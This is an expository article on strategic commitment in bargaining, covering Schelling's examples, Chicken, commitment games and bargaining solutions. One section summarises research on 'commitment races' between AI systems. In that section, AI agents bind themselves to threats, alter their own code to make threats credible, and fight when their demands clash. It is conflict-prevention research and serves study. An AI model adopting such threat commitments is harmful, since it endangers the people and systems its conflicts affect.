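# Strategic commitment in bargaining by restricting the options an agent considers

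## Games, bargaining and four ways an option can be missing

In game theory, a strategic commitment is a step a player takes before play that binds the player's later choices and that the other side can observe or infer. In one kind of commitment, a player gives up an action, or hands the game to someone with fewer actions, and ends up better off than with the full set. Schelling (1956) gave the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining*, for negotiators who gain by restricting their own options. Later writers studied a stranger case, in which a player has an action available without knowing it.

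### One sale as a game

Nora wants to sell a van. A dealer will give her $6,000 for it at any time. A florist would pay up to $10,000 but doesn't need it. For simplicity, Nora and the florist each write down one price, either $9,000 or $7,000, without seeing the other's. If Nora's asking price is above the florist's offer, they don't trade. Otherwise they trade at the price halfway between the two. The table gives each side's gain over having no deal, in thousands of dollars, with Nora's gain first.

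| | Florist offers $9,000 | Florist offers $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora asks $9,000 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nora asks $7,000 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

A table like this describes a normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Nora expects an offer of $9,000, her best response is to ask $9,000, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If she expects $7,000, her best response is to ask $7,000, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

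A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others'. For example, it is an equilibrium for both players to write $9,000. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains the usual reason for caring about equilibria. Players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one of them, believing it, would want to do something else.

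A strictly dominated action does worse than some other action, whatever the other players do. If Nora had a third option, asking for $5,000, she would gain 1 or 0 under the halfway rule, depending on what the other player does. Asking for $7,000 would gain her 2 or 1 in the same cases, so she would never have a reason to ask for $5,000.

The disagreement outcome is what each side has if they don't reach an agreement. Here, Nora has the dealer's $6,000 and the florist has no van. The table shows this outcome as 0, 0.

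A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and a strict one also leaves somebody better off. Every sale in the table is a strict Pareto improvement on no sale.

### Why the price is hard to settle

The van game has a second equilibrium, in which both write $7,000. Both sides do better in either equilibrium than if they disagree. Nora prefers the $9,000 equilibrium and the florist prefers the $7,000 one, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will play. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and it is the main reason bargaining is hard.

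Real haggling involves more than two possible prices, which makes the problem harder. Any price between $6,000 and $10,000 is better for both than walking away. So whatever price is proposed in that range, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price, and the other knows it. Schelling concluded that "there is no resting place". Each side concedes only because it expects the other not to, and that expectation depends on what the other expects.

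The van game has one more equilibrium, in which each side names $9,000 or $7,000 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, Nora asks $9,000, the florist offers $7,000, and the sale falls through. Because of these failed sales, each gains $1,500 on average, instead of the $2,000 each would gain by splitting the difference.

Myerson gives a harsher example. Two people stand near an asset worth 99, and each must claim it or defer. If only one claims, that person gets it. If both claim, they fight, and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person gets the asset, and in another the second does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims with probability 0.99 and has an expected payoff of zero. They fight about 98% of the time, and each person's expected loss from fighting equals their expected gain from being the only one to claim.

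In the van sale somebody always has a reason to hold out, but in another of Myerson's examples the players agree about what would be best. Two people can be friendly or aggressive towards each other. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. Both outcomes are equilibria. Anyone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets 0, so two people who expect aggression from each other can stay stuck at 20 for a long time, even though both would prefer to be friendly and get 50.

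John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling objected that any theorist could see his own rule as self-enforcing once everybody accepted it, which doesn't help people decide which rule to accept. In many real cases, something outside the payoffs, such as custom or precedent, settles the matter by drawing everyone's attention to one equilibrium. If sellers in Nora's town always get their asking price, both sides will expect $9,000 and both will write it.

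Another way out, unlike custom, is to change the game itself by removing the bottom row of the table, so that Nora can only ask $9,000. The florist now gains 1 by offering $9,000 and nothing by offering $7,000, so the only equilibrium left is the one Nora wanted. Having fewer options leaves her $3,000 better off than she would be with no sale to the florist. This depends on the florist knowing that the row is gone. A florist who still thinks Nora might ask $7,000 may well offer $7,000, and Nora would then sell the van to the dealer for $6,000.

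### Principals and representatives

People often bargain through somebody else. The principal is the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake. The representative is the human or software agent that does the bargaining, and the counterpart is the other side.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, starts with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that have an oil-rich desert between them. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or keep the army at home on the defensive and let the other side have it. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide, because it trusts the commission's judgement above its own. The obvious instruction is "do whatever you think is best for us". Under this default, the commissions, acting as representatives, play the original game as well as they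 can.

Good representatives do not solve the selection problem. Even if the two commissions are brilliant and loyal, both may send the army, since each has a respectable argument for being the one that demands. Much of the economics of delegation is about agents with their own interests, but Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives have none. They ask whether the principals can give narrower instructions that never leave any principal worse off than the default would, however the representatives play. They call such instructions safe Pareto improvements.

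### Four ways for a low price to go missing

Suppose Nora hands the sale to her nephew Sam. The option of accepting $7,000 could be missing in several senses, and three terms help distinguish them. A feasible option is an action the player could in fact take. A represented option is one that appears in the player's own model of the game, so the player can choose it or reason about it. A restriction is any step after which a player or representative chooses from fewer options than were feasible.

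**Removal.** Nora lists the van in an online auction with a reserve price of $9,000, which the site's rules don't let anyone lower until the auction closes. Neither Nora nor Sam, who answers questions about the mileage, can now accept $7,000, so the option is no longer feasible, and the florist can see this from the listing. Schelling gives a similar example involving a buyer. A company's buyer has authority to pay at most $16,000 for a house, the directors cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this.

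Penalizing an option is slightly different from removing it, though the effect is often the same. Schelling also imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. He can still pay $17,000, but it would cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him.

**Prohibition.** There is no auction this time. Sam has the keys and the papers, and Nora tells him not to accept less than $9,000. Accepting $7,000 is still feasible, because Sam can agree to it and sign. It is also represented, because Sam knows that Nora has forbidden it.

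The law shows that telling an agent not to take an option does not remove it. In an illustration to section 237 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872, reproduced on the legal site lawx.in, an owner consigns goods to an agent with orders not to sell below a fixed price. The agent sells for less to a buyer who doesn't know of the order, and the contract binds the owner. American law has a similar doctrine called apparent authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), the principal must honour the deal if the outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief was based on something the principal said or did.

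So a secret floor does very little for Nora. The florist doesn't know about it, so it can't affect her offer, and if Sam ignores it, Nora probably has to hand over the van anyway. Telling the florist about the floor gives her a reason to offer more, and makes it hard for her to say later that she reasonably believed Sam was free to sell at $7,000. But Nora can still ring Sam that evening and change her mind, and the florist can work that out.

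**Unawareness.** Now Nora gives no instruction about the price. Sam has never sold anything, and he treats the $9,000 on the windscreen like the price on a tin of soup. He could take less, and nobody has ruled it out, but that option is not in his model of the situation.

This is different from thinking that a low sale is unlikely or unwise. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes a lack of conception from ordinary uncertainty, which is a lack of information. Someone facing risk can list the relevant possibilities and assign them probabilities, while someone facing ambiguity can list them but has trouble assigning the probabilities. An unaware person's list omits some possibilities, and the person doesn't realize they are missing.

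To the florist, Sam may look much like a seller with a locked reserve. But she can undo his restriction by asking whether he'd take $7,000, because the question adds that option to his model and he then has to consider it.

The same fragility appears in the theory. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), Schipper calls many games with unawareness "self-destroying" because players may discover new actions during play, and their understanding of the game can change after a single round.

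Being unaware of an action can lead to different play than not having it, even when nobody mentions the action. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows this with two people choosing a concert. If both hear Bach, she gets 3 and he gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both hear Stravinsky, and both get nothing if one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. He likes a third concert, Mozart, best whatever she does. If both go to Mozart, she gets 2.

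Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town that he can reach only in her car, and she keeps the car. He knows that she could have had a payoff of 2 by lending it, so he infers that she is after the 3 from Bach and goes to Bach as well. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in their own town, but he has never heard of it and she doesn't mention it. He still can't choose Mozart, but he hasn't seen her turn anything down, so either of the other concerts remains a reasonable guess.

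**Mistaken belief.** In the last case, Sam is able and permitted to accept $7,000, and he knows it. The florist thinks he can't, perhaps because he told her so or because she saw an old listing with a reserve. The option is missing only from her beliefs about Sam. While she believes this, she will offer $9,000, just as she would have in the auction. If it turns out that she can't raise more than $8,000, Sam can still accept a lower offer and sell.

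Nora is therefore sometimes better off if the florist falsely believes she is restricted than if she really is, but the florist may be hard to convince. Schelling remarks that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and he advises a house buyer who wants the seller to believe in a limit of $16,000 to make the limit real. Professional rules are another obstacle. An American Bar Association opinion quoted by the Oregon State Bar lets a lawyer understate what a client is willing to pay, but not invent a missing option. The lawyer may say that the client does not wish to settle for more than $50 when the client's board has authorised more, but may not say that the board formally disapproved any higher figure.

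A player can also be wrong about what the counterpart believes. In an example from *Games with Unawareness* (2020), Alice has a third action that she thinks Bob doesn't know about. Without it, the game would have an equilibrium in which each player gets 3. She expects Bob to play his part in that equilibrium, so she plans to use the third action and get 4. But Bob knows about the action and knows that she thinks he doesn't, so he plays his best response to it. She gets 0 and he gets 1, whereas each would have gotten 2 in the only equilibrium of the full game.

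Alice's third action did not help her. If she could have given it up where Bob could see, they could each have got 3. Nora's reserve price, by contrast, benefits her at the florist's expense. It can also hurt Nora. If the florist's limit is really $8,500, the locked auction ends without a sale and the van goes to the dealer for $6,000, when Sam might have got $7,500 without the restriction. The question throughout is when a missing option improves the outcome, for whom, and how much risk it creates for the principal.

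## Removing one's own options before play

Someone who chooses alone never gains from having fewer options. Suppose Nora has five written offers for her van and loses two. Either the best offer is still there and she takes it, or it is gone and she settles for something worse. In symbols, if B is a subset of A, the maximum of u(a) over B is at most the maximum of u(a) over A. This assumes only that she picks the best available offer and that reading the offers takes no time or effort.

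In a game, her payoff is u(a, b), where b is the counterpart's action. The inequality still holds for any fixed b, but b may change when the counterpart sees that A has shrunk to B. Any gain from the restriction must come from that change.

### Schelling's argument

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. His 1956 essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

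His argument has four premises, any of which can be false: the option is gone, the counterpart knows it, the counterpart's best response changes as a result, and the change favours the player who gave up the option.

A house buyer who bets $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 may not really have removed the option of paying more. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the other bettor a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the other bettor with nothing. The bet then only shifts the haggling from the buyer to the other bettor. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to find them all.

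The penalty a player arranges for himself also has to be large enough to make his threat believable. In one of Schelling's games, one player needs a penalty of at least 4, while his opponent needs only 3. If the available penalties all lie between 3 and 4, only the opponent can make a believable threat, and she wins.

The counterpart also has to know about the restriction, which is why Nora's secret floor did little for her. Schelling describes union officials who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They stir up their members so much that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less, and they need management to see this. Staking one's reputation works the same way, so both the opening demand and the final deal have to be public. A side with no public of its own may therefore insist on secret talks.

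The counterpart's best response may also stay the same. If Nora rules out asking $5,000, which she would never have done anyway, the florist has no reason to change her offer. And a counterpart may be unable to concede that far, like the florist with a limit of $8,500.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers, Ida and Max, head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with Ida's first:

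| | Max dares | Max swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ida dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ida swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and one in which both randomize. To find the last one, let p be the probability that Max dares. Ida expects −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p from daring and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from swerving. She is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which gives p = 1/6. By the same calculation for Max, Ida also dares with probability 1/6. Each expects 3 − 2/6 = 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash on average once in 36 games.

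Now suppose Ida throws her steering wheel out of the window and Max sees it. She can no longer swerve. Max gets −9 if he dares and 1 if he swerves, so he swerves. Ida gets 5, and Max gets 1 instead of the 8/3 he expected.

It matters which option she removes. If she had rigged the car so that it could only swerve, Max would have dared and she would have got 1. A fine for swerving could work in place of throwing out the wheel, but it would have to be more than 10, the difference between her payoff of 1 from swerving when Max dares and −9 from crashing. With a smaller fine, she would still rather swerve and pay than crash.

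Suppose both drivers must decide at the same moment whether to throw out their steering wheels, and that if neither does, they play the randomized equilibrium above. Throwing out the wheel gives a driver −9 if the other does it too and 5 otherwise. Keeping it gives 1 if the other driver throws theirs out and 8/3 otherwise. This choice is itself a game of Chicken. In its randomized equilibrium, each driver throws out the wheel with probability 7/37, about 19%, and expects 87/37, about 2.35. If neither could remove the wheel, each would expect 8/3, about 2.67. The option to remove it also raises the chance of a crash from 2.8% to 5.4%.

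The drivers could instead agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and turns the coin down. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim that she does. Earlier theorems show that binding joint agreements can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself, but the players still have to agree on one.

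### Choosing which actions to keep

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies games with a first stage like the one with the steering wheels. Players choose which of their strategies to keep, then play the game that remains. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that is an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows the plans. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

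Renou worked out all the equilibrium payoffs of such games. One of his applications is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play it a known number of times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason in the round before, and so on back to the start. Renou found that if the players can first give up some of their strategies for the whole series, they can reach an efficient result, meaning one with no strict Pareto improvement.

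In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) study two players who each choose a number from an interval, such as a price or a tax rate. They assume that payoffs vary continuously and that each player's payoff has a single peak in her own number, whatever the other player chooses. Before play, both players simultaneously restrict themselves to a smaller interval. There is no penalty for doing this, and nobody can undo it.

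They apply the model to countries that compete for mobile capital by cutting taxes. In an invented example, a country with tax rate t, whose neighbour has rate s, raises revenue of t(12 − t + s). Its best response to s is (12 + s)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both countries tax at 12 and each raises 144.

Now North fixes its rate at 16, while South promises not to go above 14 but keeps the right to go lower. South's best response to 16 is 14. North raises 160 and South raises 196, so both raise more than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

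This works because South kept its lower rates. If South had fixed its rate at exactly 14, North would have done better by choosing 13, which would have raised 169. But South can still answer 13 with 12.5, and North would then raise only 149.5. South's ceiling also helps, because it keeps South at 14 however high North goes, so North gains nothing by going above 16. Without the ceiling, North would prefer a rate of 18, knowing that South would follow it up to 15.

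Bade and colleagues prove that any outcome players can reach by restricting themselves can also be reached when one player fixes a single number and the other sets a ceiling or a floor at her best response to it. Testing whether an outcome is reachable therefore requires checking only four pairs of restrictions. In the tax example, the reachable outcomes are those in which one country sets a tax between 12 and 18 and the other gives its best response. If each country had to either fix one rate or stay completely free, only the outcomes at the two ends of that range would be reachable.

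The countries still can't achieve full cooperation. If both taxed at 20, each would raise 240. But if North bound itself to 20, South would rather stay free, tax at 16 and raise 256. Bade and colleagues show that at least one player always ends up playing a best response, and that the reachable outcomes are inefficient except in special cases. Letting the players narrow their intervals over several rounds doesn't help. However, *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), the published version of the paper, emphasizes that some games have reachable outcomes that are better for both players than every Nash equilibrium.

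Real players often can't choose just any interval. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier consider a leader who has to pick from a given list of sets of actions, which together include everything she could do. If the list divides her range into separate intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get by moving at the same time as the other player and what she would get by fixing one action first. With other lists, being able to commit can leave her worse off than in the worst equilibrium without commitment.

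### Giving up actions one round at a time

Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, study two-player games with a finite number of actions, in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The players delete actions in rounds. In each round, a player can delete some of her actions, pass, or give up the right to delete anything later. Each deletion lowers her payoff by too little to change which outcomes she prefers. Dutta and Ishii consider only equilibria in which players don't randomize over deletions.

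Here is one of their examples, with names added for the actions. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| Row guards | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Grabbing is better for Column whatever Row does. Row knows this and guards, so each gets 1. If Column visibly gives up grabbing, Row trusts her and each gets 3. Column gains by deleting the action that was always her best, and unlike in Chicken, the other player gains too. Under Dutta and Ishii's rules, 3 each is the only possible result, since Column would never settle for 1 when she can delete grabbing at little loss and get 3.

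The order of deletions can matter. In a larger example, the only equilibrium of the original game again gives each player 1, but they could get 3 each if both gave up a tempting action. If Column gives hers up first, Row can commit to his, which gives him 7 and her −3. If Row gives his up first, Column can safely do the same. A single round of simultaneous deletions can't get them 3 each. So Bade and colleagues' finding that extra rounds add nothing depends on their assumptions about intervals and single-peaked payoffs.

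Dutta and Ishii's main result is that players always reach the best equilibrium in pure coordination games and in games like Myerson's, where two players can be friendly or aggressive and agree on which equilibrium is best. They can do so without deleting any options. If Row expected the bad equilibrium, she could delete everything except her part in the good one, and Column would then play his part. So when she deletes nothing, he can infer that she already expects the good one.

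The result depends on several assumptions. If deletions were free, both players could lock themselves into a bad equilibrium, and neither would have a reason to do otherwise. Players must also have the right to give up later deletions. In one game, the best equilibrium gives the players 10 and 13, but without this right they can end up with 4 and 3, because each deletes her best action for fear of an even worse result if she doesn't. The result also fails if players randomize over deletions. Dutta and Ishii exclude such randomizing, arguing that an equilibrium without it always exists and that equilibria with it depend on the exact costs of deleting.

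In other games, being able to delete actions can hurt both players. Dutta and Ishii give an example with three actions each, where the original game's only equilibrium gives each player 8. With deletion, the players can end up with 6 each. Both delete their best action and keep an unattractive one only to punish a partner who doesn't delete. If Row kept her best action, Column would use the punishing one, and Row would get 4. The published version, *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (2016), describes a trade-off between commitment and deterrence. A player who deletes more actions makes her intentions clearer but has fewer ways to punish.

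### Removing the other side's options

A player may be able to restrict her counterpart's options instead of her own. Pei (2016), in *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?*, shows that this can hurt the player who does it if there is a limit on how many actions she can remove. The following game, constructed for illustration, shows how. Row's payoff comes first, and Row can remove at most one of Column's actions.

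| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Centre | 9, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 8, 3 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions a third of the time, and Row's expected payoff is 4. Removing any single option lowers her payoff. If she removes Right, she has no reason to play anything but Top, so Column answers with Middle and Row gets 3. Removing Middle also leaves her with 3, and removing Left leaves her with 2.

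Row wants Column to play Left, but Column does so only because Row sometimes plays Bottom. Row plays Bottom as a hedge when she can't tell whether Column will play Middle or Right. If either of those options is removed, she stops playing Bottom, so Column stops playing Left. If she could remove both, she would get a payoff of 9.

If Row can remove as many of Column's actions as she likes, she can never make herself worse off by doing so. When Column randomizes, Row's payoff is an average over his actions, so she does at least as well by leaving him only the action that is best for her. If Column doesn't use an action in an equilibrium, that equilibrium survives when Row removes the action. Pei gives general conditions under which removing an opponent's actions can't hurt.

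*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* reports a simulation that deleted one of a player's actions in randomly generated games and compared average payoffs across all the Nash equilibria before and after. The deletion usually helped that player less than a third of the time, and helped the other player about half the time. A player who can choose what to delete, or whether to delete anything, should do better. These frequencies also may not carry over to real bargaining games, where payoffs are not random.

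### Races to commit

Schelling imagines a culture in which anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer is absolutely bound by it. If the buyer and seller of a house know each other's limits, whoever speaks first wins. If the seller first says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer must either pay $19,000 or go without the house.

Then he has them bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer once it is signed, but the other side doesn't know about it until the letter arrives. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Both are then bound and there is no sale, although any price between $16,000 and $19,000 would have suited them both.

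Even a short delay in noticing the other driver's commitment can lower both drivers' average payoffs. Suppose Ida and Max will each throw out their steering wheel at a random moment in the next minute, unless they have already seen the other do it. If they see it instantly, one of them gets 5 and the other gets 1, for an average of 3. If it takes five seconds to notice, both wheels go out in about 16% of games, and each driver's average falls to about 1.1. A one-second delay is enough to bring the average slightly below the 8/3 they could expect with no way to commit.

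A player who can't receive messages has an advantage in such a race, provided the other side knows she can't. News of the other side's commitment can't reach her in time to stop her, so the other side has to hold back. If neither player can receive messages, neither has this advantage and a clash becomes more likely.

Kokotajlo applies this to advanced AI systems in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. For Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits first depends on the order in which it learns about others and makes its own decisions, not on clock time, so it may want to commit before it has thought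 much about them.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could hope for. When they meet years later, one makes a demand that it considers fair but the other considers bullying, and they fight because neither can back down.

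One objection is that a capable system would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early can make it choose before it is wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI system might bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

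One possible defence is for Max to dare slightly more than one time in six even after he sees that Ida has thrown out her wheel. Her expected payoff from throwing it out is then below 8/3, so she has no reason to do it. But once her wheel is gone, Max would rather swerve every time, so he has to bind himself to the policy beforehand. Like any other commitment, this defence can fail if Ida learns of it too late, after she has thrown out her wheel.

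*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, notes that credible commitments could both help and hurt. AI systems might be able to promise to cooperate if the other side makes the same promise, but they might also lock in incompatible demands.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the delay in showing that a commitment is real could matter for two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Before they bargain, each can commit to limits on the procedure it will use, such as never accepting less than half. Each then tries to show the other that its commitment is real, which may take time. The bargaining phase begins once each knows the procedure the other has chosen. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, they can't agree, and each does whatever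 it decided to do in that case, which may include fighting.

A commitment can be a conditional procedure rather than a fixed demand. For example, Alice could demand everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. DiGiovanni assumes that the commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, and leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers. He doesn't assume that the agents correctly predict each other's commitments, so they can still make incompatible demands.

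An agent in this model can also refuse to receive news. Alice might want to use a sophisticated procedure that she can't yet prove she will follow. Meanwhile, Bob could lock in a high demand, hoping she will adjust to it. She can remove his reason for doing so by visibly closing the channel through which she would learn of his demand, but the danger is that Bob may close his own channel too.

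## How the set of possible agreements shapes a bargain

When Nora sets a reserve price of $9,000 on her van, she removes every sale below that price from the set of deals she and the florist could make. In one branch of bargaining theory, researchers try to predict the agreement using only what each side would gain from each deal in this set, without considering who speaks first or who can make threats.

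*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) defines a bargaining problem as a set of payoff pairs that two players could reach, plus a disagreement point, the pair they get if they don't agree. The set is convex, so it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The players can reach the points in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from the set in each problem.

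### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The best-known rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the Nash solution is the pair (x₁, x₂) that maximizes the product of the two players' gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). Nash assumed that both players are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

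He showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The first is that no other available deal is better for both players. The second is that if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff. The third is that measuring a player's payoff on a different scale doesn't change the deal. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that if some agreements disappear but the chosen one is still available, the players still choose it.

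Nash defended this condition with a thought experiment. Suppose two people would settle on a certain deal. They should be willing to promise each other not to look for deals outside some smaller set that contains it. They lose nothing by promising this, so the smaller set should have the same solution.

Nash's proof relies heavily on the independence condition. He first rescales the payoffs so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because if one did, some mixture of it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose members add up to at most 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions imply that the answer is (1, 1). Independence then implies that the answer stays the same when the added pairs are removed.

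Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which starts from the best payoff each player could get in any agreement that the other would prefer to disagreement. The rule gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. It meets Nash's first three conditions but not independence. Instead, it satisfies monotonicity, which means that if new agreements become possible and neither player's best possible payoff changes, neither player ends up with less.

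### A limit on concessions

Suppose two players are splitting 1, and both get 0 if they disagree. Both rules give (1/2, 1/2). Now suppose player 1's principal visibly forbids her representative to concede more than 0.4, and nobody can lift the limit. Among the remaining splits, the product of the shares is largest at (0.6, 0.4), so under the Nash solution the restriction raises player 1's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

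If player 2's share is limited to 0.5, the even split is still available and remains the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes because player 2's best possible share has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while player 1's is still 1. Player 1 must now get twice as much as player 2, which gives (2/3, 1/3).

If the limit is L, player 1 gets the larger of 1/2 and 1 − L under the Nash solution, and 1/(1 + L) under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

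| Most that player 1's side may concede | Player 1's share, Nash | Player 1's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Deleting an agreement that nobody would have chosen can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter some belongings. Under the Nash solution, Bill keeps his box and gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. If the box were nailed to the floor and couldn't be traded, the Nash solution would be the same. Bill also keeps the box under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but nailing it down raises his gain from about 11.2 to 11.4. This is because the most Jack could hope for falls from 8.5 to 8.2, which weakens his claim.

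To gain from a restriction under the Nash solution, a principal would therefore need to remove the agreement the players would otherwise have reached. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she would need to lower the counterpart's best possible payoff. If a deletion changes neither player's best possible payoff, monotonicity implies that neither player gains from it. If it lowers only the principal's best possible payoff, only the counterpart can gain.

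The reverse can also happen. Suppose the efficient deals run in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), so the Nash solution is (1, 0.7). Some deals are then deleted, leaving efficient deals that run from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (1, 0). Each player's highest possible payoff is still 1, but the Nash solution moves to (0.75, 0.75), which raises player 2's payoff from 0.7 to 0.75. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same deletion lowers both players' payoffs from about 0.77 to 0.75.

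Both rules keep the chosen deal when a deletion leaves that deal available and doesn't change either player's best possible payoff. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) notes that both therefore satisfy a weaker form of independence.

Peitler thinks a rational arbitrator would follow neither rule. If two people want one indivisible item, both rules recommend tossing a coin for it. But someone who maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Peitler proposes rescaling each player's payoffs so that disagreement is 0 and the best possible payoff is 1, then choosing the outcome that maximizes the sum of the rescaled payoffs.

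Under this rule, a mild limit on what player 1's side may concede can leave her worse off. With no limit, every full split of 1 is equally good. If her side may concede at most 0.8, player 2's best possible share is 0.8, and after rescaling, a given amount counts for more in his share than in hers. The rule therefore gives him the full 0.8, and the result is (0.2, 0.8). A tighter limit of 0.4 helps her, giving (0.6, 0.4), just as under the Nash solution.

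All these calculations assume that the counterpart can't change what is being bargained over. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) discusses a case in which he can, where a seller of information negotiates with a buyer's software agent that has a fixed budget. According to the paper, a budget cap would normally just shrink the gains available to both sides, but a strong cap could work as a commitment to pay less. The seller might respond by handing over less. Suppose the information is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so the Nash price is 50. If the buyer's agent can pay only 30, the seller can offer three-fifths of the information, which is worth 60 to the buyer and has a Nash price of 30. The buyer then gains 30 instead of 50.

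Finally, suppose both principals limit their representatives to conceding at most 0.4. Neither player can now get more than 0.4, so no available agreement divides the whole amount. If the players can throw away the remaining 0.2, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give (0.4, 0.4). If each principal has instead told her representative to bring home at least 0.6, no deal is possible. As in Chicken, each restriction would have helped the principal who imposed it if the other had not imposed one. Predicting how often principals will end up in this situation requires a model of how the players bargain, because bargaining solutions take the set of agreements as given and always pick something from it.

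### Committing between offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the standard model of haggling. Two players take turns proposing how to split a total of 1, and every share loses some of its value with each round that passes without agreement. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a share in the next round is worth 90% of the same share now.

Proposing first is an advantage in this model. Let v be the proposer's share. If the responder refuses, he becomes the proposer and gets v one round later, which is worth δv to him now. The proposer therefore offers him δv and keeps v = 1 − δv, so v = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder gets 0.474.

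*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) adds a stage at the start of each round in which both players simultaneously and visibly commit to a minimum share. Committing costs players a small fraction of the share they commit to, and the commitment lapses if the round ends without a deal. Miettinen and Perea suggest that this fits principals who set limits for one meeting and send new instructions after it fails.

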